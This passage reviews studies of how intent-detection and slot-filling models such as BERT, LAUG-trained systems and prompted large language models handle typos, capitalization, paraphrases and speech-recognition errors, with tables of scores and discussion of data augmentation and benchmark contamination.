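Sengupta and colleagues chose seven alterations that were common in requests to real assistants. For five of them, trained annotators rewrote about 100 to 240 test requests by hand, changing only the carrier phrase and skipping requests they could not alter sensibly. Specialists then checked a quarter of each set and found at least 95% of those requests realistic. For the other two alterations, a program either capitalized every letter or misspelled 15% of the words, using a public collection of real spelling mistakes.

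The table gives the scores (%) of a joint BERT model trained on the ordinary data. SNIPS already contains punctuation, so Sengupta and colleagues did not add any.

| Alteration | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of the original requests) | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Abbreviations ("2" for "to") | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
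| Capital letters | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| Other word forms ("start booking") | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Punctuation | 98.9 | 87.8 | – | – |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |

Paraphrasing the test requests lowered intent accuracy by 18.6 points on ATIS and 0.2 points on SNIPS. That is about 40 more wrong intents among 217 requests on ATIS, and less than one among 197 on SNIPS.

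One reason is that the model depends on single carrier words in ATIS, such as "flight". The ATIS paraphrases also differed more from the originals. Their BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences and is 1 for identical texts, was 0.42, compared with 0.54 for SNIPS. The intents probably matter too. Most ATIS intents concern air travel, so a question about flights may differ from one about fares by only one noun. The SNIPS intents cover topics as different as weather and restaurants, so almost any content word is enough to identify the intent.

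The tiny drop on SNIPS therefore does not show that the model understood the paraphrases. *GLARE* (2026) describes a similar problem with a program that matched fixed word patterns and seemed robust to rewording only because it ignored sentence structure.

Slot F1 fell on both datasets even though the annotators left the slot values alone. Abbreviations lowered it by 16.5 points on ATIS and 8.9 on SNIPS. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that BERT had been trained on general abbreviations like "@", but not on travel terms like "tix". An abbreviation can also remove the evidence for a slot, as when "2 NYC" replaces "to NYC".

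### How capital letters drive the averages

Sengupta and colleagues report that intent accuracy fell by an average of 13.5% and slot F1 by 18.9 points. Capital letters account for much of both losses. The next table averages results across the altered test sets, with and without the capital-letter ones. The last row shows the model after their best training method, which added altered copies of the training requests.

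| Average score (%) | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alterations | 86.6 | 78.6 | 85.8 | 78.7 |
| Without capitals | 89.0 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Without capitals, after the best training | 94.4 | 92.7 | 98.8 | 95.3 |

Without capitals, the SNIPS model lost no intent accuracy, and its slot F1 fell 3.6 points from its score on the original requests, instead of 18.3. Sengupta and colleagues report that the training raised slot F1 on SNIPS by 15.6 points, but without capitals the gain is about 2 points.

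The loss from capitals comes from choosing a case-sensitive version of BERT. Converting every request to lower case would make "BOOK" and "book" identical without extra training. Lower case seems to do little harm in newer models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models without training them on the task and found no measurable loss from lower case among the 28 that did reasonably well on unaltered requests. Typos did the most damage in that study.

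### Fillers, sound-alikes and synonyms that are not synonyms

Programs can alter far more requests than people can, but they may change the meaning by accident. *NATURE* (Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) applies ten automatic edits to ATIS, SNIPS and NLU-ED, which has about 25,000 requests and 69 intents. Four of the edits add a filler such as "like" or "if you can", five replace a word with a supposed synonym, and one replaces a word with a similar-sounding one. Each altered request has only one edit.

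The "random" set applies an edit chosen at random, while the "hard" set applies the edit that left a BERT model least confident in the correct answer. The table shows exact match (%) for a different model built on BERT.

| Test requests | ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 87.9 | 67.8 |
| Filler before the verb | 85.6 | 79.3 | 65.7 |
| Filler at the end | 54.1 | 13.1 | 53.6 |
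| Similar-sounding word | 72.5 | 45.3 | 57.6 |
| Verb "synonym" | 63.6 | 66.7 | 56.5 |
| Adverb "synonym" | 43.9 | 41.9 | 45.4 |
| Random edit | 66.5 | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| Hard edit | 34.9 | 12.9 | 38.9 |

The position of a filler mattered a lot on SNIPS. A filler at the end hardly changed intent accuracy (98.3% to 97.7%), but it lowered slot F1 from 95.0% to 72.1%. Many SNIPS requests end with a slot value, so the model may have treated "if you can" as part of a playlist name or title. Adding or removing a final punctuation mark had a similar effect, and exact match on SNIPS fell to 20.4%. This drop is surprising if SNIPS contains as much punctuation as Sengupta and colleagues indicate. The two groups may have prepared the data differently.

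Some of the fillers carry meaning, however. For example, "right now" could reasonably be a time in a weather request, and a model that labels it as one would lose credit for a sensible answer.

The synonyms are even less reliable, because a language model proposed words that would fit the gap, and many of those words don't mean the same thing as the original. In one example, "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" became "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist", which sounds like a different intent. If a request had no adverb, the program replaced a noun, which is how "add tune" became "add prior". Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues conclude from the large drops that models depend on particular adverbs and adjectives, but some of those drops must come from requests that no longer make sense.

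In a survey, 14 researchers judged the slot labels reasonable about as often for altered requests as for clean ones. But they accepted the intent labels of only 87% of the altered requests, compared with about 98% of the clean ones. On the random sets, the model's intent accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points, and changes in meaning could explain the entire drop. The hard sets probably contain more wrong intent labels, because an edit that changes the intent is the kind that lowers a model's confidence in the original label.

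### Simulated speech

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* introduced LAUG, a toolkit that imitates spoken as well as written requests. It makes four kinds of alteration:

- Word changes replace, insert, swap or delete words outside the slots, or put in a new slot value and update the label.
- Paraphrasing uses a language model to write a new request from the correct frame. The program then discards requests with missing or extra details.
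- Simulated speech recognition turns the text into synthetic speech and back into text, so that "for 3 people" may become "free people".
- Disfluency adds pauses, repeated words, false starts and corrections, at rates taken from recorded telephone conversations.

Annotators checked 1,000 requests of each kind and judged at least 95% of them reasonable and at least 96% of their labels correct. The next table gives a BERT model's F1 score (%) for intents and slots together on MultiWOZ, a large collection of conversations about travel and restaurants. The third column shows the score after further training on altered requests of all four kinds, and the last shows how much of the original drop in score this recovered.

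| Test requests | Ordinary training | With altered copies | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4 | 93.3 | |
| Word changes | 91.0 | 92.2 | 52% |
| Paraphrases | 88.5 | 89.5 | 19% |
| Speech recognition | 82.4 | 89.9 | 68% |
| Disfluency | 86.0 | 92.7 | 91% |

Speech recognition did the most damage, probably because it altered 41% of the slot values, though only 15% of the words. Most of the damage from disfluency came from one pattern, in which the speaker corrects a slot value, as in "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge." When the researchers left out these corrections, BERT regained 5.1 of the 7.4 points it had lost. Such a regular pattern is easy to learn from examples, which would explain why the training recovered nearly all of the loss from disfluency. Paraphrases have no such pattern, and the training recovered less than a fifth of the loss they caused,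 even though the same program wrote the training and test paraphrases.

### Transfer from one alteration to another

The remedy in these studies is again data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of sentences. It works best in the last stage of training, when the model learns its task. When Sengupta and colleagues added misspellings to the general text that BERT trains on before that stage, slot F1 on misspelled ATIS requests rose only from 86.5% to 86.8%. Adding misspellings to the ATIS training requests raised it to 94.6%.

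Training a model on sentences altered in one way can also make it more robust to sentences altered in another way. Sengupta and colleagues call this cross-noise robustness transfer, and their ATIS results include several clear cases.

| Added to the ATIS training data | Tested on | Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Paraphrases | Intent accuracy | 77.8 | 91.0 |
| Paraphrases | Synonyms | Intent accuracy | 76.8 | 91.8 |
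| Misspellings | Abbreviations | Slot F1 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| Abbreviations | Misspellings | Slot F1 | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| Paraphrases | Punctuation | Slot F1 | 87.8 | 93.1 |

Synonyms and paraphrases both vary the carrier phrase, while misspellings and abbreviations both split words into unfamiliar pieces. The result in the last row arose because a program made the training paraphrases by translating requests into Chinese and back, and the translation software often added punctuation.

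Sengupta and colleagues say that training on other kinds of altered text does not affect performance on capitalized requests. This is true on SNIPS, but on ATIS, training on misspelled copies raised slot F1 on capitalized requests from 22.7% to 50.1%, perhaps because misspelling and capitalization both produce short word fragments.

The LAUG study found almost no transfer between kinds of alteration. It removed one kind of altered copy at a time and retrained BERT on the other three. Without disfluent copies, the score on disfluent requests was 85.2%, slightly below the 86.0% from ordinary training. Without copies altered by speech recognition, the score on those requests was 83.5%, only 1.1 points above ordinary training. The two studies are compatible if transfer requires that the alterations cause errors for the same reason, since practice with synonyms doesn't teach a model to handle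 "sorry I mean". MultiWOZ wording is probably also more varied than ATIS wording, so added variety may help less there.

The best method in Sengupta and colleagues' study mixed all the alterations, in proportions tuned on validation data. Adding a penalty whenever the model gave different outputs for a request and its altered copy lowered the average gain in slot F1 on ATIS from 14.4 to 11.9 points. Training on ATIS took 57 minutes with the mixture instead of 13, which is still short.

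A language model can also write the additional requests, but some may drift toward a different intent. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) checks whether each new request is closer to another intent than to its own and, if so, has the language model rewrite it.

### Typos improve and rewordings do not

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, tested augmentation on a test set of 861 requests, each with five altered versions written by crowd workers. The scores are slot F1 (%) for a BERT-based model before and after training on copies with random letter changes.

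| Version | Example | Ordinary training | With letter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | i am looking for a museum to visit | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| Typos | i 'm loking for a musem to visit | 67.6 | 78.0 |
| Speech errors | i am looking four a museum two visit it | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| Paraphrase | can you recommend a nice museum nearby | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Simplified | please recommend a museum | 87.7 | 86.9 |
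| Wordier | a long sentence about enjoying museums | 84.4 | 83.8 |

The letter changes helped with typos and, to a lesser extent, speech errors, but scores on all three kinds of rewording fell slightly. Copies designed to imitate the rewordings did little better. Randomly deleting words raised BERT's score on simplified requests by only 0.3 points, and randomly inserting words lowered its score on wordier requests by 0.3. Real users shorten or lengthen a request by restructuring it, which is hard to imitate by changing words at random.

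The pairs in this test are not perfectly matched because crowd workers sometimes changed details. In one wordier version, "a ticket for one" became "a ticket for me", which removed the slot for the number of people. The annotators relabeled these requests, but the two versions no longer test exactly the same slots.

Models that write out the slot values had the same difficulty. In *DemoNSF*, Dong, Hui and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a text-to-text language model, to restore misspelled requests, fill in hidden slot values and tell clean requests from altered ones. They also placed a similar altered request, with its slots marked, before each new request. F1 rose from 62.4% to 76.6% on typos and from 81.1% to 87.6% on speech errors. It rose by only about one point on paraphrases and wordier requests, though it rose by 5.8 points on simplified ones.

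Real requests often contain more than one problem. Liu and colleagues used software to add typos in slot values, synonyms and irrelevant text to SNIPS. Separately, these lowered a recurrent model's slot F1 from 93.9% to 55.7%, 80.8% and 71.2%. Together, they lowered it to 33.0%. If each alteration had removed the same proportion of the score whether or not the others were present, the result would have been

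93.9 × (55.7/93.9) × (80.8/93.9) × (71.2/93.9) = 36.3%

The combined effect is therefore only a little worse than one would predict from the separate effects. Training with letter changes and calculated noise raised the score on the combined test to 56.6%. On a similar test, Dong and colleagues raised T5's score from 47.9% to 55.1%.

### Noise in the word vectors

*Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (Cao, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of calculated noise as Yan and colleagues, but applies it to every word rather than only to open-vocabulary slots. The noise does not imitate any particular mistake, and the loss covers both intents and slots.

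The noise can disrupt one task much more than the other, which makes training unstable. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues added a penalty equal to the difference between the relative increases in the two losses:

α = |(I′ − I)/I − (S′ − S)/S|

Here I and S are the intent and slot losses on the original request, and I′ and S′ are the losses after adding noise. If noise raises the intent loss from 0.02 to 0.03 and the slot loss from 0.40 to 0.44, the relative increases are 50% and 10%, and the penalty is 0.40.

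They then tested the models on altered spellings, which neither model had seen in training. Slot F1 is in %.

| Model on SNIPS | Original | One slot word misspelled | One carrier word misspelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 89.7 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 62.5 |
| Recurrent with noise | 93.7 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 67.9 |
| BERT | 96.7 | 90.8 | 80.6 | 72.8 |
| BERT with noise | 96.9 | 91.7 | 81.2 | 73.1 |

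Misspelling a carrier word did more harm than misspelling part of a slot value, so the models clearly relied on the carrier phrase. In one request, misspelling "is" and "series" made a recurrent model predict a restaurant booking and label "app store" as a city.

For the recurrent model, noise raised the score on misspelled requests by an average of 6.2 points. It also added 4.0 points on the original requests, so a better model overall accounts for much of the gain. BERT gained only 0.6 points on misspelled SNIPS requests and 1.8 on misspelled ATIS requests.

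Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy on words missing from the training data, using unaltered test requests. On SNIPS, the recurrent model labeled 84.8% of these words correctly, up from 77.2%. Its accuracy on neighboring words rose from 86.2% to 92.8%, which suggests that the unknown words had been causing errors there too. Because the test requests contained no artificial noise, the gain cannot come from a match between training noise and test noise.

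### Rewriting the request instead of the training data

A system can also alter the user's request, turning an unfamiliar wording into a familiar one. Ray, Shen and Jin (2018), in *Robust Spoken Language Understanding via Paraphrasing*, did this only when the model was unsure of its first answer. The model's confidence in a request is the smaller of two numbers, the probability of the predicted intent and the average probability of the slot tags:

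S_slot = exp[(1/m) Σ log P(yⱼ)]

where m is the number of words and P(yⱼ) is the probability of the tag chosen for word j. If the confidence is below 0.8, the system produces two paraphrases, and the final answer is a majority vote.

One version of the system keeps the slot values and replaces carrier words that the model is uncertain about. It might turn "i need a flight from chicago to san francisco on a thursday" into "show me a flight from chicago to san francisco on next thursday". The new wording is more typical of ATIS, though "next" makes the date more specific than in the original request. The other version rewrites the whole request, which it learned to do from pairs of training requests with the same intent and slot types.

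On the standard ATIS test, the gains in intent accuracy for a recurrent model were below one point. They were larger for RASA, an open-source system with a simpler classifier. With 3,500 training requests, RASA's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 91.6%. Ray and colleagues also tested 1,000 long, complicated requests that a program had assembled from parts of ATIS and linguists had checked. On these requests, the recurrent model's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.3% with 500 training requests, but only from 82.7% to 83.2% with 3,500.

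Slot F1 hardly changed in any of the ATIS tests, possibly because averaging can hide an isolated low-confidence tag. If a model gives nine tags a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.2, S_slot is still 0.84, so the system leaves the request unchanged. The method also cannot help when the model is confident but wrong, which is likely when one carrier word strongly suggests the wrong intent.

### When the same program makes the training and test noise

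If one program alters both the training and the test requests, a model may learn the patterns in that program's changes. In machine translation, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that models trained on artificial spelling errors handled the kinds they had seen, but only models trained on natural errors could translate text with natural errors reasonably well.

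*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on artificial errors did help models handle natural ones if the artificial errors included inserted and deleted letters, which the earlier study had left out. But success with one kind of natural variation may not carry over to another. In *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022), models trained on natural rewordings did worse than the original model on informal internet text.

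The evidence from intent detection and slot filling is similarly mixed.

| Test | Training noise | Test noise | Before (%) | After (%) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, SNIPS slots (Sengupta and colleagues) | A rule | The same rule | 5.0 | 90.2 | 90% |
| Disfluency, MultiWOZ (LAUG) | LAUG | LAUG | 86.0 | 92.7 | 48% |
| Misspellings, ATIS slots (Sengupta and colleagues) | Simulated keyboard errors | Collected human errors | 86.5 | 94.6 | 60% |
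| Typos, BERT (Liu and colleagues) | Random letter changes | Crowd workers | 67.6 | 78.0 | 32% |
| Spoken requests, MultiWOZ (LAUG) | LAUG | Real speakers | 65.2 | 69.1 | 11% |

The result for misspellings is encouraging because the training and test errors came from different sources and the test errors were real, unlike those in Guo and colleagues' test. Sengupta and colleagues based their simulated errors on the keyboard layout and on how often people insert, delete, replace or swap letters.

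The last row comes from the only test here in which real people spoke their own requests. The researchers took 120 combinations of intents and slots from MultiWOZ and asked users to say each one in two ways. Speech recognition software turned the 240 recordings into text. BERT scored 65.2% on these transcripts, compared with an average of 87.0% on LAUG's altered requests, so the simulation made real speech look much easier than it was.

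Training on LAUG's copies raised BERT's score on real speech by 3.9 points, close to the 4.1-point average gain on simulated requests. But it reduced errors by only 11%, compared with 31% on the simulated requests. A recurrent model gained 3.2 points, which makes it less likely that BERT's gain was chance.

An analysis of BERT's errors suggests which kinds the extra training reduced. Errors involving unfamiliar wording fell only from 21 to 20, while those related to speech fell from 14 to 11 and those related to noise from 12 to 10. These numbers are small, but they fit the results on paraphrases. Training on the altered copies helped the model more with damaged words than with new ways of asking.

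Even this test used the same speech recognition software as the training data. It also isn't paired, since the users composed new requests. Scoring BERT on exact transcripts of the recordings would have shown how much of the 28-point drop from the original MultiWOZ test came from recognition errors and how much from the wording.

Realistic test data remain hard to get. For *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026), researchers working with a procurement software company had to add artificial noise to public datasets because the company could not share its customers' conversations. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) instead bases its alterations on real errors from keyboards and transcription software. It notes that AI transcription increasingly rewrites what a speaker said, which none of the older tests imitate.

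### The cost on ordinary requests

Training on altered copies sometimes lowers the score on unaltered requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unusual requests are. If training costs c points on ordinary requests and gains g points on altered ones, it raises the overall score only if the share of altered requests is greater than

c / (c + g)

After training with LAUG, BERT lost less than 0.1 points on the original MultiWOZ requests and gained 4.1 on the altered ones, so the training improves overall results if about 2% of requests resemble the altered ones. Training on Sengupta and colleagues' mixture of alterations lowered slot F1 on ordinary SNIPS requests from 97.0% to 95.8%. Excluding changes in capitalization, the average gain on altered requests was about 1.9 points, so nearly 40% of requests would have to be unusual for overall results to improve. Including capitalization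 lowers that threshold to about 7%, but a company could handle capitalization by converting text to lower case.

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues doubled their training data by adding examples with a mixture of misspellings, synonyms and other word changes. Averaged over three datasets, this lowered exact match by 2.4 points on the original requests and raised it by 4.4 on the randomly edited ones, so the training improves overall exact match only if more than about 35% of requests are like the edited ones. On NLU-ED, it slightly lowered both scores, so it would not have helped with any mix of requests.

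The most damaging case is a fix by Liu and colleagues that trained a recurrent model to give similar tag probabilities for a request and its misspelled copy. On SNIPS, it lowered slot F1 from 93.9% to 76.3% on clean requests and from an average of 72.9% to 61.9% on altered ones. It raised both scores on their crowd-written test.

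## Large language models given the same tasks

A large language model can detect intents and fill slots without training on labeled requests. The developer writes a prompt that describes the task, lists the allowed intents or slot types and includes the user's request, and the model writes the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some without changing the model's parameters.

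In most of the earlier tests, a value or phrasing is unseen if it does not appear in the training requests. A prompted model has no training requests, only pretraining on a huge body of text that outsiders usually cannot inspect.

### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

Like BERT, large language models build unfamiliar words from smaller pieces, so no word is OOV in the sense of missing from the model's word list. OOV can also mean missing from the training data. In that sense, every test word is OOV for a zero-shot model if only labeled requests count as training data, but hardly any word in SNIPS is OOV if the pretraining text counts too. The pretraining text may even include the test requests.

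*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that C4, a collection of web text for pretraining, contained the test sets of several benchmarks from GitHub, a code-sharing site that also hosts copies of SNIPS and ATIS. ChatGPT could reproduce parts of popular benchmarks. *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that the main way to detect overlap between test sets and pretraining text requires the full pretraining text and can miss reworded copies. The check for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words, which is longer than the average SNIPS request.

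The earlier measures are affected to different degrees.

| Measure | Prompted model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on OOV tokens or unseen values | No clear meaning | Shows what is new relative to the fine-tuning data only |
| Score on open-vocabulary slots | Still works | Still works |
| Re-split dataset | Changes only which requests are in the test | Tests transfer beyond the fine-tuning data |
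| Paired altered sentences | Still works | Still works |

Paired sentences remain a usable test for large language models because they compare the same model on two wordings, whatever its training data. But if the model has memorized the original request and its labels, its original score is too high, and part of the drop after rewording comes from losing that advantage.

### Values newer than the model

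The closest replacement for a list of OOV tokens is a list of words that came into use after the model's cutoff, the date when its training text ends. *KoAGE* (2026) tests language models on new Korean words. Given only the word, commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the words from before their cutoff and 11.1% of the later ones. Adding a sentence that showed the word in use raised the score by about 20 points. Each model defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, however good it was overall, which suggests that the drop is not only due to newer words being harder.

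Slot filling may be less affected, because a model can label a new song title if it recognizes that it is a song, even if it can't explain it. In *KoAGE*, models scored 85.9% on words they could not define when they selected an answer instead of writing a definition.

A list of new words would still miss many new slot values. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), which collected new English usage from 2020 to 2023, includes "ice" as a term for a gasoline or diesel car parked in an electric charging space. Language models tended to take such words literally. Film and song titles also often consist of familiar words, so a slot-filling test should use the release date of the film or song, not the age of the words, to decide whether a title is new.

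*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) sorted entities, including 10,895 films and 8,448 songs, into known and unknown by prompting a model for details such as a film's director or a song's album. Researchers could use the same method to divide the titles in a slot-filling test. But a model might recognize a song title without being able to name its album, and each model would have a different set of unknown titles, which makes two models hard to compare.

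Testing on unpublished data partly avoids overlap with the pretraining text. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) used GPT models to correct speech-recognition transcripts in West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. The corrections improved transcripts from both a private and a public dataset, so overlap was probably not the main reason for the improvement. But private test requests can still contain well-known names and phrasings.

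Models can also miss a name because it resembles something familiar. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected over 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Adomite", for example, is a surname that resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short texts and tested 12 language models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini. The models found 20% to 40% fewer of these names than of popular American first names.

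This resembles the earlier finding that BERT often follows a name's usual label instead of its context. The new test is less conclusive, because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose texts that would suit either a person or a thing. A human reader might also guess wrong about "Adomite" in "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site".

### Intents from a prompt

In *Can ChatGPT Detect Intent?*, He and Garner (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on SLURP, the collection of assistant requests with 60 intents. ChatGPT identified 79.3% of intents with no examples and 83.9% with 20. Models trained on the full dataset scored between 82% and 89%.

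Many of the errors came from SLURP's labeling conventions. For example, SLURP labels one request for news about the stock market "question answering: stock", while ChatGPT labeled it "news: query". He and Garner examined 100 of ChatGPT's errors and judged 79 to be reasonable answers. If that share holds for all its errors, about 97% of its answers were acceptable. They did not examine the trained models' errors in the same way, so this does not show that ChatGPT performed better than those models.

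*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model prompted without examples, and finds that the better method depends on the dataset. On ATIS, RoBERTa was right 95.9% of the time and Claude 84.1%. Even a simple classifier based on word counts reached 95.2%. ATIS has combined labels such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often gave a plausible combination that was not the official one.

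On CLINC150, which has 150 intents and some unsupported requests, the two models scored almost the same, 89.1% and 88.5%, but made different errors.

| CLINC150 test requests | RoBERTa (%) | Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 supported requests | 96.0 | 89.2 |
| 1,000 unsupported requests | 58.1 | 85.6 |
| All | 89.1 | 88.5 |

RoBERTa was better at supported requests and Claude at recognizing unsupported ones. Based on these figures, Claude would do better overall if more than about 20% of requests were unsupported. In the test, 18% of requests were unsupported.

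Rodrigues and Vas also trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half. It scored zero because its output layer had no entries for the new intents. Claude scored 93.9% when its prompt listed the new intents. This is the clearest advantage of prompting, but it concerns new labels rather than new ways of asking for a supported action.

Intent classification on SNIPS no longer distinguishes between models. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80% on SNIPS without task-specific training. One of them, BLOOM-7B, reached 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged only 20.8% across all the datasets.

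### Slots need more guidance

Early prompted models did far worse on slots than on intents. In He and Garner's experiments, ChatGPT's slot F1 on SLURP was 12% to 13%, compared with 78.2% for a trained model. SLURP has 56 slot types with overlapping meanings. It labels Uber as a "transport agency", for instance, but other companies as a "business name". A short prompt can hardly convey all such conventions, which a model can learn from thousands of examples.

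Fine-tuning seems to solve most of this problem. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on SLURP. It reached a slot F1 of 83.9% on exact transcripts.

Hacioglu and colleagues saw an even larger change with a one-billion-parameter model on their call-center conversations. Without fine-tuning, the model found 73% of the slots, but only 4% of its predictions were correct. Fine-tuning raised its F1 from 8% to 92%. GPT-4o wrote the reference labels, so the 92% measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

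Fine-tuning does not always help small language models. *SmartIntent* (2026) fine-tuned two on smart-home commands. Qwen3.5-4B's score for identifying the right device rose from 63.5% to 84.4%, and its score for actions and their details rose from 72.0% to 85.1%. Gemma-4-E2B's device score fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, while its score for actions and details rose by only two points.

Taggers may still be better at finding where a slot starts and ends. *SCOPE* (2026) compared a system built on a language model with several trained taggers on air traffic control instructions. The language model had the best intent accuracy, 95.2%, but its slot F1 was 91.4%, compared with 93.2% for the best tagger. The paper attributes the tagger's advantage to labeling word by word, which suits precise boundaries, while a language model interprets the whole instruction. The language model still got the entire frame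 right more often (68.9% against 64.9%), partly because its intent accuracy was more than ten points higher than the tagger's.

None of these studies scores open-vocabulary slots separately. Boundary errors matter most for long titles and messages, so the gap on those slots could be larger than the gap in overall scores.

### Typos, speech errors and rewordings

*Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT's slot filling on SNIPS with artificial noise. Its F1 fell from 59.7% on clean requests to 42.1% with typos, 34.8% with speech errors and 26.1% with all the types of noise together.

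They also used small samples from the crowd-written test that Liu and colleagues used, with 30 requests of each kind. The table compares ChatGPT with PSSAT, a smaller model trained to cope with noise. In the last column, the prompt includes one example value for each slot type. All figures are slot F1 in %.

| Test requests | PSSAT, trained | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, example values |
|---|---|---|---|
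| Original | 96.4 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| Typos | 68.3 | 40.7 | 62.2 |
| Speech errors | 85.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Paraphrase | 91.5 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Simplified | 89.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Wordier | 85.8 | 55.6 | 71.8 |

ChatGPT lost 16 points on paraphrases when it was given no examples, three times as much as PSSAT lost, but it lost nothing when it was given example values. The examples may have made the slot types clear enough that the wording mattered less. However, the test used so few requests that each score could easily be off by ten points.

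More recent models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose to typos. In the test of 41 open-weight models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on the unaltered requests from MASSIVE, a voice-assistant dataset with 60 intents. It scored 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by 11.7 points. The related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4% on the unaltered requests and lost only 1.3 points.

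Clean accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much typos will hurt a model. But with typos, the two models scored almost the same, at 60.1% and 61.1%, so a user who makes many typos would notice little difference between them. The experiment used 500 requests and a single random set of typos, so the exact losses could differ in another run.

The largest commercial models are also sensitive to small changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful word-level change in each test, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both models date from 2025, so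 the figures do not measure the best current systems. The test questions are also longer and harder than requests to an assistant.

### Smaller losses and lower scores

A generative model's score can drop less on noisy text than a BERT-style model's and still be lower. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model on event detection in Bangla news. The task is to find the word that signals an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and label it with one of 40 types. As in slot filling, both the label and the boundaries must be right.

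They fine-tuned every model, first on clean news text and then on news text plus automatic transcripts of television news. BanglaBERT and XLM-R are BERT-style models, and Llama 3.1 8B is a generative model whose prompt included definitions of the events. The table shows F1 in %, with every event type weighted equally. The average loss weights transcripts and typos equally.

| Model and training data | Clean news | Speech transcripts | Typos | Average loss (points) |
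|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large, news | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 14.6 |
| XLM-R Large, news | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 2.7 |
| BanglaBERT Large, news and transcripts | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 | 7.9 |
| XLM-R Large, news and transcripts | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news and transcripts | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 | 1.0 |

After training on clean news, Llama's average score dropped far less on noisy text than BanglaBERT's or XLM-R's. But its score on that text was 54.9%, barely above BanglaBERT's 54.3% and below XLM-R's 59.2%. Broscheit and colleagues consider a model more robust than another only if it has both a smaller loss and a higher score on the difficult test. By that definition, Llama was more robust than BanglaBERT but not more robust than XLM-R.

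Training on transcripts roughly halved the average loss of the BERT-style models, but nearly all of the improvement was on transcripts, and their scores on typos rose by only one or two points. This fits the earlier evidence that training on one kind of noise transfers poorly to kinds that cause different errors. Llama gained seven points on typos, but it gained about as much on clean text, so the extra training data probably made it better at the task overall.

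Only the typo test is paired. The transcripts contain different sentences from the news test, so some of the loss on them may come from differences in topic or style.

Sijan and colleagues also separated typos in the event word from typos in the words around it. With 40% of words misspelled, the larger generative models were significantly better when the event word was misspelled. When only the surrounding words were misspelled, most of the differences were not significant. If slot filling works the same way, generative models should help more with misspelled slot values than with misspelled carrier phrases.

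### Requests in spoken form

Many assistants take spoken requests, and a speech recognition error can change the request before a language model reads it. In He and Garner's test, ChatGPT's intent accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.0% when they replaced exact transcripts with the output of recognition software that got about one word in six wrong. Asking GPT-3.5 to correct 1,000 transcripts with errors raised their word error rate from 25.6% to 32.4%, because the model produced more fluent sentences without recovering the original words. The later Frisian results suggest that newer GPT models are better at correcting transcripts.

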